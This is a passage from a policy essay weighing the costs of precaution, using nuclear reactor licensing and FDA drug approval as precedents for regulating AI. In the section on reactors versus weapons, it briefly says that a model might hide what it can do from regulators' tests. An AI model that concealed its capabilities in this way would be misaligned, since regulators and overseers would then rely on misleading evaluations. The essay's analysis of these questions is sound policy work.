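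The other complication is that nobody may learn anything from waiting. If the company knows no more after a year of testing, it faces the same gamble with less to gain, and publication is then worth only 12 units. Prof serious describes a circle in which uncertainty justifies restrictions that preserve the uncertainty. The remedy in that essay is a public observatory that collects data, incidents and near misses, and reports directly to authorities that can quickly restrict a dangerous use. Some lessons come only from wide use, but others can come from tests and limited releases, so a delay is easier to defend when its supporters can say what they expect to learn from it.

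The swine flu programme shows that much also depends on how quickly a government can respond. In March 1976 one of the government's advisers suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the signs of a pandemic were clearer. By some accounts, the head of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues discussed the idea during a break and rejected it, because people might fall ill and die before the doses reached them. They had reason to worry, since in the 1957 pandemic, as Hansen and Tickner recount, health workers had given only about a quarter of the doses when the massive outbreaks began. No pandemic came in 1976, so the stockpile would have been the better choice, but it would have been a poor one if the virus had returned and the government had been slow. Winter and Bullock make the same point about AI. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government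 that wants to wait for evidence has to start preparing long before it arrives.

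## Nuclear power as the critics' main precedent

Critics who want an example of precaution that killed people usually choose nuclear power. Aaronson made the argument in *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, when he was working on AI safety at OpenAI and people kept telling him that its chatbots put humanity at risk. He thought of the activists who fought reactors in the 1970s and 1980s because they feared weapons proliferation, meltdowns and radioactive waste. He had never read of any activist who had doubts. He wrote that by "tying up nuclear power in endless bureaucracy", they drove up its cost, forced the world to rely on fossil fuels and created the conditions for today's climate crisis.

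Aaronson is mostly warning against certainty. He imagines a further twist in which warming from fossil fuels turns out to be the only thing preventing an ice age, so the activists saved civilisation after all. He offers this as a reason to distrust anybody's detailed story about AI, whether it ends in paradise or extinction. He was also arguing against a fairly narrow proposal, the withdrawal of ChatGPT, which had a hundred million users and, as far as he knew, had killed nobody.

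The argument depends on three claims: that precaution made reactors expensive, that the expense stopped utilities from building them, and that the coal and gas burned instead did more harm than the reactors would have. The evidence is much better for the third claim than for the first two.

### How an American reactor got its licence

Nuclear power has always required government permission. Private companies could not own a reactor until 1954, when Congress loosened a government monopoly on atomic energy. In 1957 Congress capped what companies would owe after an accident, because insurers would not cover the full risk. Nobody can therefore compare the regulated industry's costs with those of an unregulated one.

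For decades, an American utility needed a construction permit to build a nuclear plant and an operating licence to run it. It applied for the permit with a preliminary design, and for the licence when the plant was nearly finished. Each time it had to show that the plant would be safe, and opponents could demand a hearing and then go to court. The regulator, which was the Atomic Energy Commission until 1975 and has been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) since then, had no firm deadline.

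Because construction began before the design was complete, new requirements often arrived while crews were at work. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned through the control cables, and the NRC responded with new fire-protection rules. Many more rules followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Utilities had to redesign half-built plants and sometimes tear out finished work, while paying interest on the money they had borrowed.

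Courts and state governments also had vetoes. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to weigh each plant's environmental effects itself. The commission largely stopped issuing licences while it rewrote its procedures. A 1976 California law barred new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their most radioactive waste, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983. The United States still has no permanent disposal site for that waste.

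Suffolk County had no authority to license reactors, but it stopped the Shoreham plant on Long Island by refusing to help prepare an evacuation plan, which the NRC had begun to require after Three Mile Island. The plant was nearly complete in 1983 when the county decided that the area could not be evacuated safely. The owner got a full operating licence in 1989, but by then it had agreed to sell the plant to New York State for one dollar. The plant had cost more than $5 billion and never entered commercial service.

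Critics particularly dislike the rule on radiation exposure. McDermott (2026) explains in *As Trump boosts nuclear power* that American nuclear plants and hospitals must keep doses below a fixed limit and also "as low as reasonably achievable" beneath it, a principle known as ALARA. Critics complain that the principle has no stopping point. If a utility finds a cheaper way to run its plant, it can afford more shielding, so more shielding becomes reasonable. As Aaronson describes the principle, a competitive reactor is by definition not yet safe enough.

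In practice, the NRC limited how much utilities had to spend on reducing the radioactive material that plants release. From 1975, a utility had to install extra equipment only if the equipment cost less than $1,000 for each person-rem it prevented. (A person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person, or a thousandth of a rem to each of a thousand people.) On the usual modern estimate of one fatal cancer per 2,000 person-rem, the utility had to spend up to $2 million, in 1975 money, to prevent one death, which was a generous limit. The main studies of construction costs do not measure how much the principle added to those costs.

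### Why the cost rose

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the most careful of those studies. It starts with the construction costs of 107 American plants, adjusted for inflation. Each doubling of American nuclear capacity more than doubled the cost of a plant, whereas most industries get cheaper with practice. Costs went up within all four of the standard designs that utilities built in large numbers, and in three of the four the first plant was the cheapest. The rise was therefore not just a result of companies switching to more elaborate designs.

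Eash-Gates and colleagues then took one type of plant, with a Westinghouse reactor whose basic design did not change, and split the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 into 61 accounts. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings made up 72 percent of it. According to the government database that supplied the figures, the main cause was regulation: many new safety rules, constant redesign to meet them, managers preoccupied with inspectors, and low morale as a result. This fits the critics' account well, but it is an explanation by people who knew the industry, and nobody had measured how much each cause contributed.

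To get closer to a measurement, the study examined the containment building, the airtight shell of steel and concrete around the reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. The researchers attributed about 30 percent of the increase to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on site. They attributed another 30 percent or so to research and redesign, and most of the rest to workers' performance declining for other reasons.

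The first figure covers only the direct cost of the containment building, which was 3 to 4 percent of the cost of a plant, though people sometimes quote it as regulation's share of the cost of nuclear power. The researchers also had to use judgement in assigning causes. For example, they put the NRC's tighter quality-assurance standards under research and redesign, and accepted that some of the decline in performance may have been an indirect effect of safety rules. So regulation's true share could be well above 30 percent, even for this one building.

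Between 1976 and 1987 the design of the building stayed the same, but the public paid more for it because workers installed steel 40 percent more slowly and concrete 50 percent more slowly. After 1987 most of the cost increase came from a new design that can cool itself in an emergency with little help from operators, and needs a steel shell five times as thick. That money did buy extra safety, whether or not it was worth the price.

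Poor management also raised costs. According to interviews from the period, craft workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because crews got in each other's way or waited for tools and materials. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* reports that utilities sometimes changed their contracts in the middle of a troubled project, which caused further delay while the new firms learned the job.

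However, the study leaves out interest, the main way legal delay raises the cost of a plant. It uses "overnight" costs, which assume the plant was built in a single night. Eash-Gates and colleagues note that interest made up about 35 percent of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65 percent for those begun a decade later. Interest per dollar of construction therefore rose from about 54 cents to $1.86. Some of that increase reflects the high interest rates of the time, but a utility waiting for a hearing paid those rates for longer.

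The Vogtle expansion in Georgia is a useful test of whether better licensing makes reactors cheap. The NRC licensed its two new reactors in 2012 under a newer procedure that combines permission to build with permission to operate. The utility had its operating licence before most of the construction began, so no county could keep the finished plant from opening, as Suffolk had. The project was initially estimated at $14 billion, but its total cost had passed $35 billion by the time the second reactor started in 2024. The owners of a sister project in South Carolina abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Fixing the licensing procedure did not make reactors cheap, although by then the United States had built almost none for a generation and had lost much of the necessary skill. Experience abroad suggests that this skill matters. Researchers have found that French costs fell when the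 same firm repeated the same model, and that Japanese costs were stable from 1980 to 2011.

Regulation clearly made American reactors more expensive, but nobody has a good estimate of how much it added to the cost of a whole plant. The critics also need to show that the costly rules were excessive, which a study of where the money went cannot do.

### What Germany paid to close its reactors

The harm from replacing nuclear power is easier to measure where a government closed working reactors. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors almost at once and two more by 2017. The condition of the German plants had not changed, but a quarter of a million people had marched against nuclear power, and Angela Merkel's government reversed its recent decision to let the reactors run longer.

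*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) uses hourly records from 2010 to 2017 to train a model that predicts each power station's output, then compares the predictions with and without the nuclear closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and the extra air pollution shortened lives.

The working paper put the cost of Germany's nuclear phaseout at $12 billion a year. An early version attributed 1,100 deaths a year to the additional pollution, as the Washington Examiner reported in *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. Those figures still circulate, but the version that Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha published in 2022 gives a lower cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from early deaths.

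Even the low estimate, €3 billion a year, is hard to justify as insurance against an accident. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of Fukushima at about €180 billion. To be worth €3 billion a year, closing ten German reactors would have had to prevent roughly one such accident every 60 years. The world has had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation. At that rate, ten reactors would have one about every thousand years. The policy would break even only if German reactors were much more dangerous than the world average, or if an accident cost far more than Fukushima. According to the working paper, savings on nuclear waste do not make up the difference.

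This is the strongest evidence in the critics' case, because politics, not economics, caused the closures. But it concerns reactors that already existed. A utility that closes a working reactor gives up cheap electricity from a plant it has largely paid for, whereas one that decides against a new reactor saves the cost of building it. The German figures therefore don't show how many people died because Americans stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s. They also depend on what replaced the reactors. Germany could have closed its coal plants first. And if the phase-out encouraged investment in wind and solar power, a comparison of two ways to run the existing system would leave out that benefit.

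### Cold homes in Japan

Japan gradually took its reactors offline, and by May 2012 none was running. Utilities bought imported fuel instead and raised their prices. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that people then used less electricity and that more of them died in very cold weather. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated about 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28 percent of the population. If the rest of the country was similar, the total was around 4,600.

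A brief for the Cato Institute compares the deaths from the nuclear shutdown with those from the Fukushima accident. No deaths had yet been directly attributed to radiation, though projections suggest about 130 eventually. An estimated 1,232 people died because of the evacuation. The brief concludes that within four years the shutdown had probably killed more people than the accident.

The evacuation complicates the comparison, because it was also a precaution. Many of those who died were old or ill and coped badly with the move. If their deaths are counted among the harms caused by precaution, the accident's own toll is very small. But the authorities could not know in the first days how much radiation would escape, and some evacuees would have received dangerous doses if they had stayed.

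The study is also better at linking prices to deaths than at showing that the shutdown was a mistake. The tsunami had just exposed a serious error in the safety assumptions for a Japanese plant, so checking the others was reasonable. It is less clear how long the checks needed to take. A government can also protect people from expensive electricity by helping them pay for heating. However, the estimate excludes deaths from the additional air pollution, so the shutdown probably caused more deaths than the study counted.

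### Accidents and the industry's survival

Aaronson blames activists and regulators for the damage to nuclear power. Defenders of precaution reply that reactor accidents did much of it. Japan turned off all its reactors because of the Fukushima accident, after protests had failed to persuade it to.

Preventing that accident would also have been cheap compared with what followed, and a little more precaution at that one site might have kept Japan's whole reactor fleet running. In 2008 engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company, which owned the plant, calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres. The plant's defences were designed for a wave of about six metres, and the company did not raise them in time. The Onagawa plant, run by another company, was closer to the epicentre. Its builders had put it on higher ground because of past tsunamis, and it shut down safely.

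The safety engineering at Three Mile Island worked. A valve stuck open, the operators misread their instruments and cut the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material, and later studies found no clear health effects among people nearby. The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl had no comparable structure when it exploded in 1986. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and a UN-convened expert group estimated that radiation could eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people. Containment buildings became very expensive in American plants, but the contrast between the two accidents is the best argument that some of the expense was worthwhile.

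After Three Mile Island, American nuclear plant owners set up their own body to inspect one another, because they realised that an accident at a badly run plant could also close well-run ones. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other" in a 1994 book of that title. AI developers may be in a similar position. If one company's model contributes to a disaster, legislators are unlikely to restrict only that company.

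The timing of the American decline also weakens the claim that activists caused it. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, but orders collapsed after 1974, and utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered in the rest of the decade. Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the oil crisis had already slowed growth in electricity demand, borrowing had become expensive, and utilities were cancelling coal plants as well.

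Critics can fairly reply that costs were climbing steeply before the accident too, partly because of new rules, and that a cheaper reactor would have survived the slump better. Falling demand probably stopped the boom, and high costs probably prevented a recovery when demand returned. If so, precaution accounts for some of the lost reactors, but considerably fewer than Aaronson's account implies.

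### Licensing reform since 2024

The US government has now accepted much of the critics' argument. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed with bipartisan support, required the NRC to license reactors more efficiently. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 went further by setting an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors. A main reason for the urgency is the electricity that AI data centres need.

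The NRC turned these instructions into rules in 2026. Hearings on contested applications used to take years, partly because they waited for the staff to finish their technical review. Under a rule from October, they will begin as soon as the NRC accepts that there is an issue to contest. Most should finish in about a year and the simplest in about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Another October rule lets applicants for a commercial licence rely on earlier government approval of a demonstration reactor of the same design. In November the agency limited its independent committee of safety experts to novel or especially important questions, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes.

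These changes mainly limit how long a veto can last. An applicant must still prove that its reactor is safe, and opponents can still demand a hearing. Fukuyama's complaint about vetocracy was that nobody could reach a decision. Giving the agency a deadline addresses that complaint while still requiring approval in advance.

The proposal to abolish ALARA is more fundamental, because it changes how much safety the law requires. McDermott reports that the NRC would keep the maximum doses but no longer require plants to keep exposure as far below them as is reasonable. Plants would instead take specified steps, which become stricter as workers' doses approach the limit. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency was "just removing the ambiguity". In July the NRC expected to finish the rule within months.

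The reforms support the critics' claim that rules stay in place after the reasons for them are gone, since the exposure principle is about 50 years old and hearings dragged on for decades before anyone set a schedule. They also show that a determined government can change such rules in a couple of years, though it can't bring back experienced builders and suppliers as quickly. If the new reactors still run far over budget under the faster procedures, that will be evidence that regulation was a smaller part of the problem than the critics believed.

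### Reactor or weapon

Winter and Bullock concede that overregulation of reactors probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths through air pollution. But they point out that nuclear physics also produced the bomb, and that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons without government interference. They expect a truly transformative AI to have military uses that might be as significant as those of nuclear fission. In their view, people who want no AI regulation at all usually assume, without quite admitting it, that AI will never become that powerful.

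Aaronson drew the same distinction in his original essay. Nuclear explosives might have had peaceful uses, such as deflecting asteroids or redirecting rivers, but governments gave those up in the 1960s because they did not want nuclear explosions to become normal. He thought GPT was nothing like a bomb. GPT-4 came out soon afterwards, and in *Quips are what I've got* Aaronson wrote that he did not dismiss the possibility that advanced AI would eventually need the same sorts of safeguards as nuclear weapons. He could imagine supporting a pause, perhaps after a single major tragedy caused by a generative model.

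Today's AI resembles a reactor in that most people use it for ordinary, useful work, so a ban would deprive them of a great deal. Most of its failures are also limited, like those of a reactor, although Alexander argues for treating AI differently because he fears this will not last. AI resembles a weapon when someone can use it deliberately to cause mass harm. A reactor's owner has a strong financial reason to prevent a meltdown, whereas a terrorist with a capable model would be trying to cause a disaster.

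Governments can distinguish civilian from military uses of uranium. Most power reactors run on fuel in which 3 to 5 percent of the uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, while a bomb typically needs about 90 percent. Fuel for a power station cannot explode like a bomb, and the machines that enrich uranium are large, expensive and difficult to build in secret. International inspectors can therefore watch enrichment plants closely and leave a country free to run reactors.

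AI has no such clean division. The knowledge that helps a model design a vaccine may also help it design a pathogen, and a model that can find software flaws is useful both to people who want to repair them and to people who want to break in. Developers can filter dangerous requests or limit access to trusted users, but only while they control the model. The closest equivalent to enriched uranium is the large supply of specialised chips needed to train a frontier model. Governments can monitor those chips, but once a model is trained, anyone who obtains its weights can copy them at almost no cost.

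It therefore makes more sense to classify particular capabilities than AI as a whole. A chatbot that writes essays needs no more permission than a word processor, and the reactor precedent is a good reason not to make it wait for a licence. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus is much closer to a nuclear weapon. Timing matters too, since Winter and Bullock add that detailed rules for nuclear weapons would probably have been foolish before anyone was developing them. An inspector can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but regulators would have to infer a model's dangerous capabilities from tests, and a model might hide what it can do.

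## Drug approval and its two kinds of error

Drug regulation provides better evidence than nuclear power of the harms of requiring approval before sale, because a drug regulator rules on dozens of new products a year and makes mistakes both by approving harmful drugs and by delaying or rejecting good ones. Critics of AI regulation cite the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as another case of precaution that kills people, while those who want an "FDA for AI" cite it as a success.

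### From false labels to proof of effectiveness

The first federal drug law, passed in 1906, let companies sell medicines without submitting anything to the government. Officials who thought a label was false had to prove it, and from 1912 they also had to prove that the seller intended fraud. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes how officials lost a case against a former shirt salesman who sold horsetail extract as a diabetes remedy, even though they showed the jury the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it.

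In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a chemical relative of antifreeze and sold it, untested, as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed 107 people, many of them children. A stricter drug bill had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's own history, and the outcry over the deaths led Congress to pass it. From 1938 a manufacturer had to show that a drug was safe before selling it. But if the FDA did not act on an application within 60 days, or 180 if it asked for more time, the company could start selling the drug.

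In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had just joined the agency's staff of seven full-time and four part-time reviewers. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) describes how Kelsey asked for better evidence at the end of the 60-day review period, then rejected a second set of studies as flawed. Merrell had not shown that thalidomide was safe, though Kelsey did not necessarily think it was dangerous. During the delay, European doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Merrell had given samples to American doctors for experimental use, and the FDA identified 17 cases in the United States, according to *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, an agency exhibit.

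Kelsey was able to block thalidomide because Merrell had to show that it was safe. If she had needed evidence that it was dangerous, Merrell would have been selling it before that evidence existed.

The thalidomide scandal led to a law that was mostly about whether drugs work. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on expensive new drugs that did little for patients, and the scandal gave him the public support he needed. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also removed the FDA's deadline, so that a drug was no longer approved automatically if the agency failed to object in time, and gave the agency authority over experiments on people. Thalidomide is a good argument for that authority and for the 1938 safety rule, but a poor one for requiring proof of effectiveness,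 because the 1938 law had already kept the drug off the market.

### Where the years go

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, and then needs the FDA's permission to test it on people. In Phase I, a few dozen volunteers usually take it so that researchers can find a tolerable dose. In Phase II, up to a few hundred patients take it, and researchers look for early signs that it works. Phase III typically compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, assigned at random. According to ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), discovery and animal testing can take up to six years, the three phases up to nine, and the FDA's review sometimes more than a year.

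The FDA's final review averaged more than 29 months in 1992, when Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for meeting target dates. The median time to approval is now 12 months for a standard application and eight for a priority one, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the fees, also says that 70 percent of new medicines once reached patients in another country first, and that about 70 percent are now approved first in the United States.

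Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* that this faster access saved between 180,000 and 310,000 years of life. Drugs that were approved under the faster system and later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000 years. Even on the least favourable figures, the gain was about three times the loss. This is good evidence that administrative delays kill people, and that money and deadlines can shorten the delays without changing what a company has to prove.

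Trials are harder to shorten because they produce the evidence. Some of that time would pass without any law, since a careful company would test its drug anyway, and nobody can learn in six months whether a treatment helps people live another five years. But the law accounts for part of it. According to an article from the Cato Institute, development took most of a decade by 1976, up from a couple of years before the 1962 amendments.

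### Two errors and their victims

| | The FDA approves the drug | The FDA refuses or delays it |
|---|---|---|
| The drug would help patients | Patients benefit | Wrong refusal: patients suffer or die without it |
| The drug is useless or does more harm than good | Wrong approval: patients suffer side effects, or rely on a treatment that does nothing | Patients avoid the harm and the expense |

With a trial of a given size, the FDA can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. It could prevent every wrong approval by rejecting every drug. A larger trial reduces both errors, but it takes longer, and if the drug works, patients who need it go without it in the meantime.

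Critics argue that officials have a strong incentive to err by rejecting good drugs rather than by approving bad ones. People harmed by a bad drug can be identified, and they can sue and have their doctors testify, while the families of patients who die waiting for a good drug blame the disease. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for keeping a drug off the market. In 1974 the head of the FDA, Alexander Schmidt, complained that Congress had held more hearings than he could count to criticise approvals, but none that he could find about a failure to approve. On this argument, even honest and competent reviewers would learn to ask for one more study.

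Patients can sometimes make themselves visible, however. In October 1988 AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The agency had already begun to let some dying patients take drugs that were still in trials. In 1992 it formalised "accelerated approval", which relies on an early sign such as a shrinking tumour and requires the company to confirm the benefit later. Such pressure can also lead to wrong approvals. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after patient groups had campaigned for it, although almost none of its outside advisers thought the evidence was good enough. The manufacturer discontinued the drug three years later.

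A company whose drug is rejected will also complain. In November 2026 Summit Therapeutics announced that the FDA had turned down ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug that China approved in 2024. In *China approved this lung cancer drug. The FDA is making Americans wait*, Singer (2026) argues that patients whose cancer is growing again should decide for themselves whether to take it. The global trial showed that adding the drug to chemotherapy held the cancer back for longer, but did not show that patients lived longer. The refusal was public, whether or not it was wrong. Nobody sees the people who needed a drug that no company developed because the trials would have cost too much.

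### Peltzman's missing drugs

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to count those drugs. He found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year based on new compounds between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the 1962 amendments, he used data from the earlier years to build a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of compounds already available. The model predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole decline to the law.

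Peltzman then estimated that the law saved consumers money on useless drugs but lost them far more because effective ones never arrived. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug spending. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a summary of his work in a libertarian magazine, put the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

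The estimate was controversial from the start, and the same journal published a comment on it by McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975). The model rests on only 15 years of data. The number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman explained this drop as part of a normal cycle that would have reversed, but it could also have been the start of a long decline as chemists ran out of easy discoveries. His comparison with Britain helps his case, since American companies introduced slightly more new drugs than British ones in 1960 and 1961 but only about half as many between 1966 and 1971. But drug research also became less productive in Britain during the 1960s, so the American law probably does not explain the whole fall.

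A more serious problem is how Peltzman identified useless drugs. He relied mainly on the market, assuming that doctors stop prescribing a drug once they learn that it does not work, and checked the results against expert ratings. After 1962 the government reviewed the drugs it had approved for safety alone since 1938, as Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024) describes. By the mid-1980s the FDA had judged more than a thousand of about 3,400 products ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of them for years, so the market was a less reliable guide than Peltzman assumed, and the law probably prevented more waste than he counted. His article also left out any gain in safety. The article is good evidence that the 1962 law kept useful drugs from patients, but weaker evidence that patients were worse off overall.

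### A threshold that depends on the disease

Peltzman judged the law as a whole, while *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) asked how strict the FDA should be for each disease. In a conventional trial, a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck, whether it treats a mild illness or a fatal one. The paper instead looked for the threshold that would minimize the total harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones. The figures here come from an earlier working paper with the same title (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015).

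They measured harm on a scale from 0, for perfect health, to 1, for death. A wrong approval harms each patient by 0.07, their estimate of the average harm from medical side effects. A wrong refusal harms each patient by the severity of the disease, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer, where existing treatments are much better. They also assumed that a new drug has an even chance of working.

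A trial with 1,345 patients in each group shows how the best threshold moves. If the FDA lets 2.5 percent of useless drugs through, the trial will also miss 10 percent of the effective ones. If the FDA accepts weaker results and lets 20 percent of useless drugs through, the trial will miss only 0.8 percent of the effective ones. For 1,000 people with pancreatic cancer, the expected harm under the strict threshold is

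1,000 × (0.5 × 0.025 × 0.07 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.71) ≈ 36,

where the first product is the harm from wrong approvals and the second is the harm from wrong refusals. The same sum for the other cases gives:

| Expected harm per 1,000 patients | Strict threshold (2.5%) | Lenient threshold (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 36 | 10 |
| Prostate cancer | 3.4 | 7.2 |

The lenient threshold is much better for pancreatic cancer and about twice as bad for prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo also let the size of the trial vary, and counted the harm to patients who wait while a larger trial recruits. The best threshold was then 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, 16.6 percent for cirrhosis of the liver, 1.3 percent for diabetes and 1.2 percent for prostate cancer. By these thresholds, the FDA is far too strict about the deadliest diseases and somewhat too lax about others. The finding that it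 is too lax depends on running larger trials, with about 2,400 patients in each group for prostate cancer. With 1,345 in each group and the same assumptions, the best threshold for prostate cancer is about 4 percent, which would make the FDA slightly too strict there as well.

The method probably overstates the case for leniency. It treats every effective drug as a cure, so it counts the whole burden of a disease as the harm from refusing one, but many cancer drugs add only months of life. If a pancreatic cancer drug removed a tenth of the burden, the best threshold in the 1,345-patient trial would fall from about 18 percent to about 5 percent. Also, if more than a quarter of useless drugs could pass, companies would profit from submitting more of them, and a new drug would no longer have an even chance of working. Neither objection justifies using a single threshold for every disease.

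### Philipson's ten trillion dollars

Philipson, who also worked on the study of user fees, made a much larger claim in 2026. A report he co-wrote for Unleash Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, estimated that cutting one year from the approval process would create more than $10 trillion in economic value. Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long* describes this as cutting a year from the FDA's review. Since that review takes about a year, most of the time saved would have to come from the trials. Philipson wants to shorten the trials that test effectiveness.

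Philipson (2026) estimates in *The FDA's New Leaders Can Unleash Innovation* that one extra year of using medical products is worth about $10 trillion. Americans spent about $676 billion on these products in 2024, and he puts their value at around 15 times their price. By the same measure, a $5 toothbrush is worth 20 times its price to someone who would pay $100 to use it for a year.

Products already on sale would gain nothing from a faster process, so this kind of benefit would build up only over decades, as new products replaced them. The calculation also leaves out wrong approvals. The multiple of 15 is for products that mostly went through effectiveness trials, and it would presumably fall if more of them did not work. Philipson's earlier study, which weighed lives lost against lives saved, is a better model for this kind of estimate.

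The FDA has nevertheless moved in his direction. In June 2026 it announced measures to speed up trials, including clearer instructions on what a company must submit before it first tests a drug on people. FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) estimates that these could save companies six to twelve months. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that a draft guideline makes one good late-stage trial, with supporting evidence, the default proof of effectiveness. Unleash Prosperity's *Hooray! FDA to Speed Up New Drugs* (2026) credits Philipson's research with helping to launch the policy, but its only evidence is that the announcement came three weeks after the study.

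### How far the comparison with AI holds

The incentive argument carries over to AI most easily. An official who approved a model that later helped someone cause a disaster would face years of hearings, but nobody would hold hearings about the people a blocked model might have helped. An AI licensing office would therefore probably tend to refuse, as the critics predict. The Bayesian analysis also suggests a way to limit the damage: set the burden of proof according to how much harm each kind of error would do. A medical model for patients with no other treatment could then be approved on less evidence than a system that can design viruses.

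But the harm from a wrongly approved drug falls mainly on patients who agreed to take it. There are exceptions, including the children whose mothers took thalidomide, but a bad drug does not spread among strangers, as an epidemic started with an AI model's help would.

A regulator can also stop a drug from doing further harm. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. An FDA scientist and colleagues later estimated that the drug may have caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States by then. Approving it was a terrible error, but it stopped causing new cases soon after sales ended. Nobody can withdraw an AI model like this once its weights are public.

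Drug trials work because researchers can agree on what to measure, such as survival after two years. Nobody has an equivalent measure for the safety of a general-purpose model, which people use for thousands of tasks its developer never tested. Trials are also bad at finding rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, researchers can say with 95 percent confidence only that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. That uncertainty is acceptable for most drugs because doctors can report rarer problems once the drug is on sale. A one-in-1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe that kills millions would be too high, and reports afterward would come too late. An approval office for AI could therefore pass a dangerous model even if it tested as thoroughly as the FDA does.

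Finally, AI developers use their models to write code and run experiments for later models, whereas a new painkiller does not help chemists invent the next one. Delay may therefore do more harm in AI than in medicine, because holding up one model can also hold up those that follow. Control over release may also come too late, since a company can use a powerful model internally while it waits for permission to sell it. The FDA avoids this problem with drugs by requiring permission before the first test on a human being. To get the same protection, an AI regulator would have to supervise work inside the laboratories, which is a much larger power than the right to refuse a product.

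### What approval gave the drug industry

The critics' account of the FDA leaves out what the industry gained. Before 1962 a company with an effective drug had no easy way to show doctors that it was better than a well-advertised useless one. Peltzman himself noted that independent certification might increase demand for new drugs, because everyone benefits from it and no private firm can easily charge for it, but he found no sign of this in the number of new drugs. The benefit may have appeared elsewhere. In Meadows's history, Steven Galson, then the FDA's head of drug evaluation, calls evidence-based medicine the agency's biggest contribution to health, because the 1962 law made the well-controlled study the standard.

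Industry lobbyists now defend that standard. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants faster approvals but also wants to keep the evidence standards, because Americans will not benefit from new treatments they don't trust (Delaney, 2026, *How FDA Can Speed Drug Innovation Without Cutting Corners*). Established companies may like a standard that newcomers struggle to afford, so their support does not prove that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. But their support does show that a demanding approval system can coexist with a large and inventive industry.

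Critics reply that trustworthy evidence does not require a veto. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one disease, doctors may prescribe it for others without further approval. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) cites this "off-label" use as one of three bodies of evidence that the agency does more harm than good. But off-label prescriptions still benefit from the safety tests that the company ran to get the first approval. And before 1962, drug companies could run controlled trials of effectiveness, but most did not run good ones until they needed them to sell a drug. AI developers already publish the results of some safety tests voluntarily, but they mostly choose the tests themselves, so a customer or official comparing two models has much less evidence than a doctor choosing between two drugs.

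## Driverless cars and the measurable cost of delay

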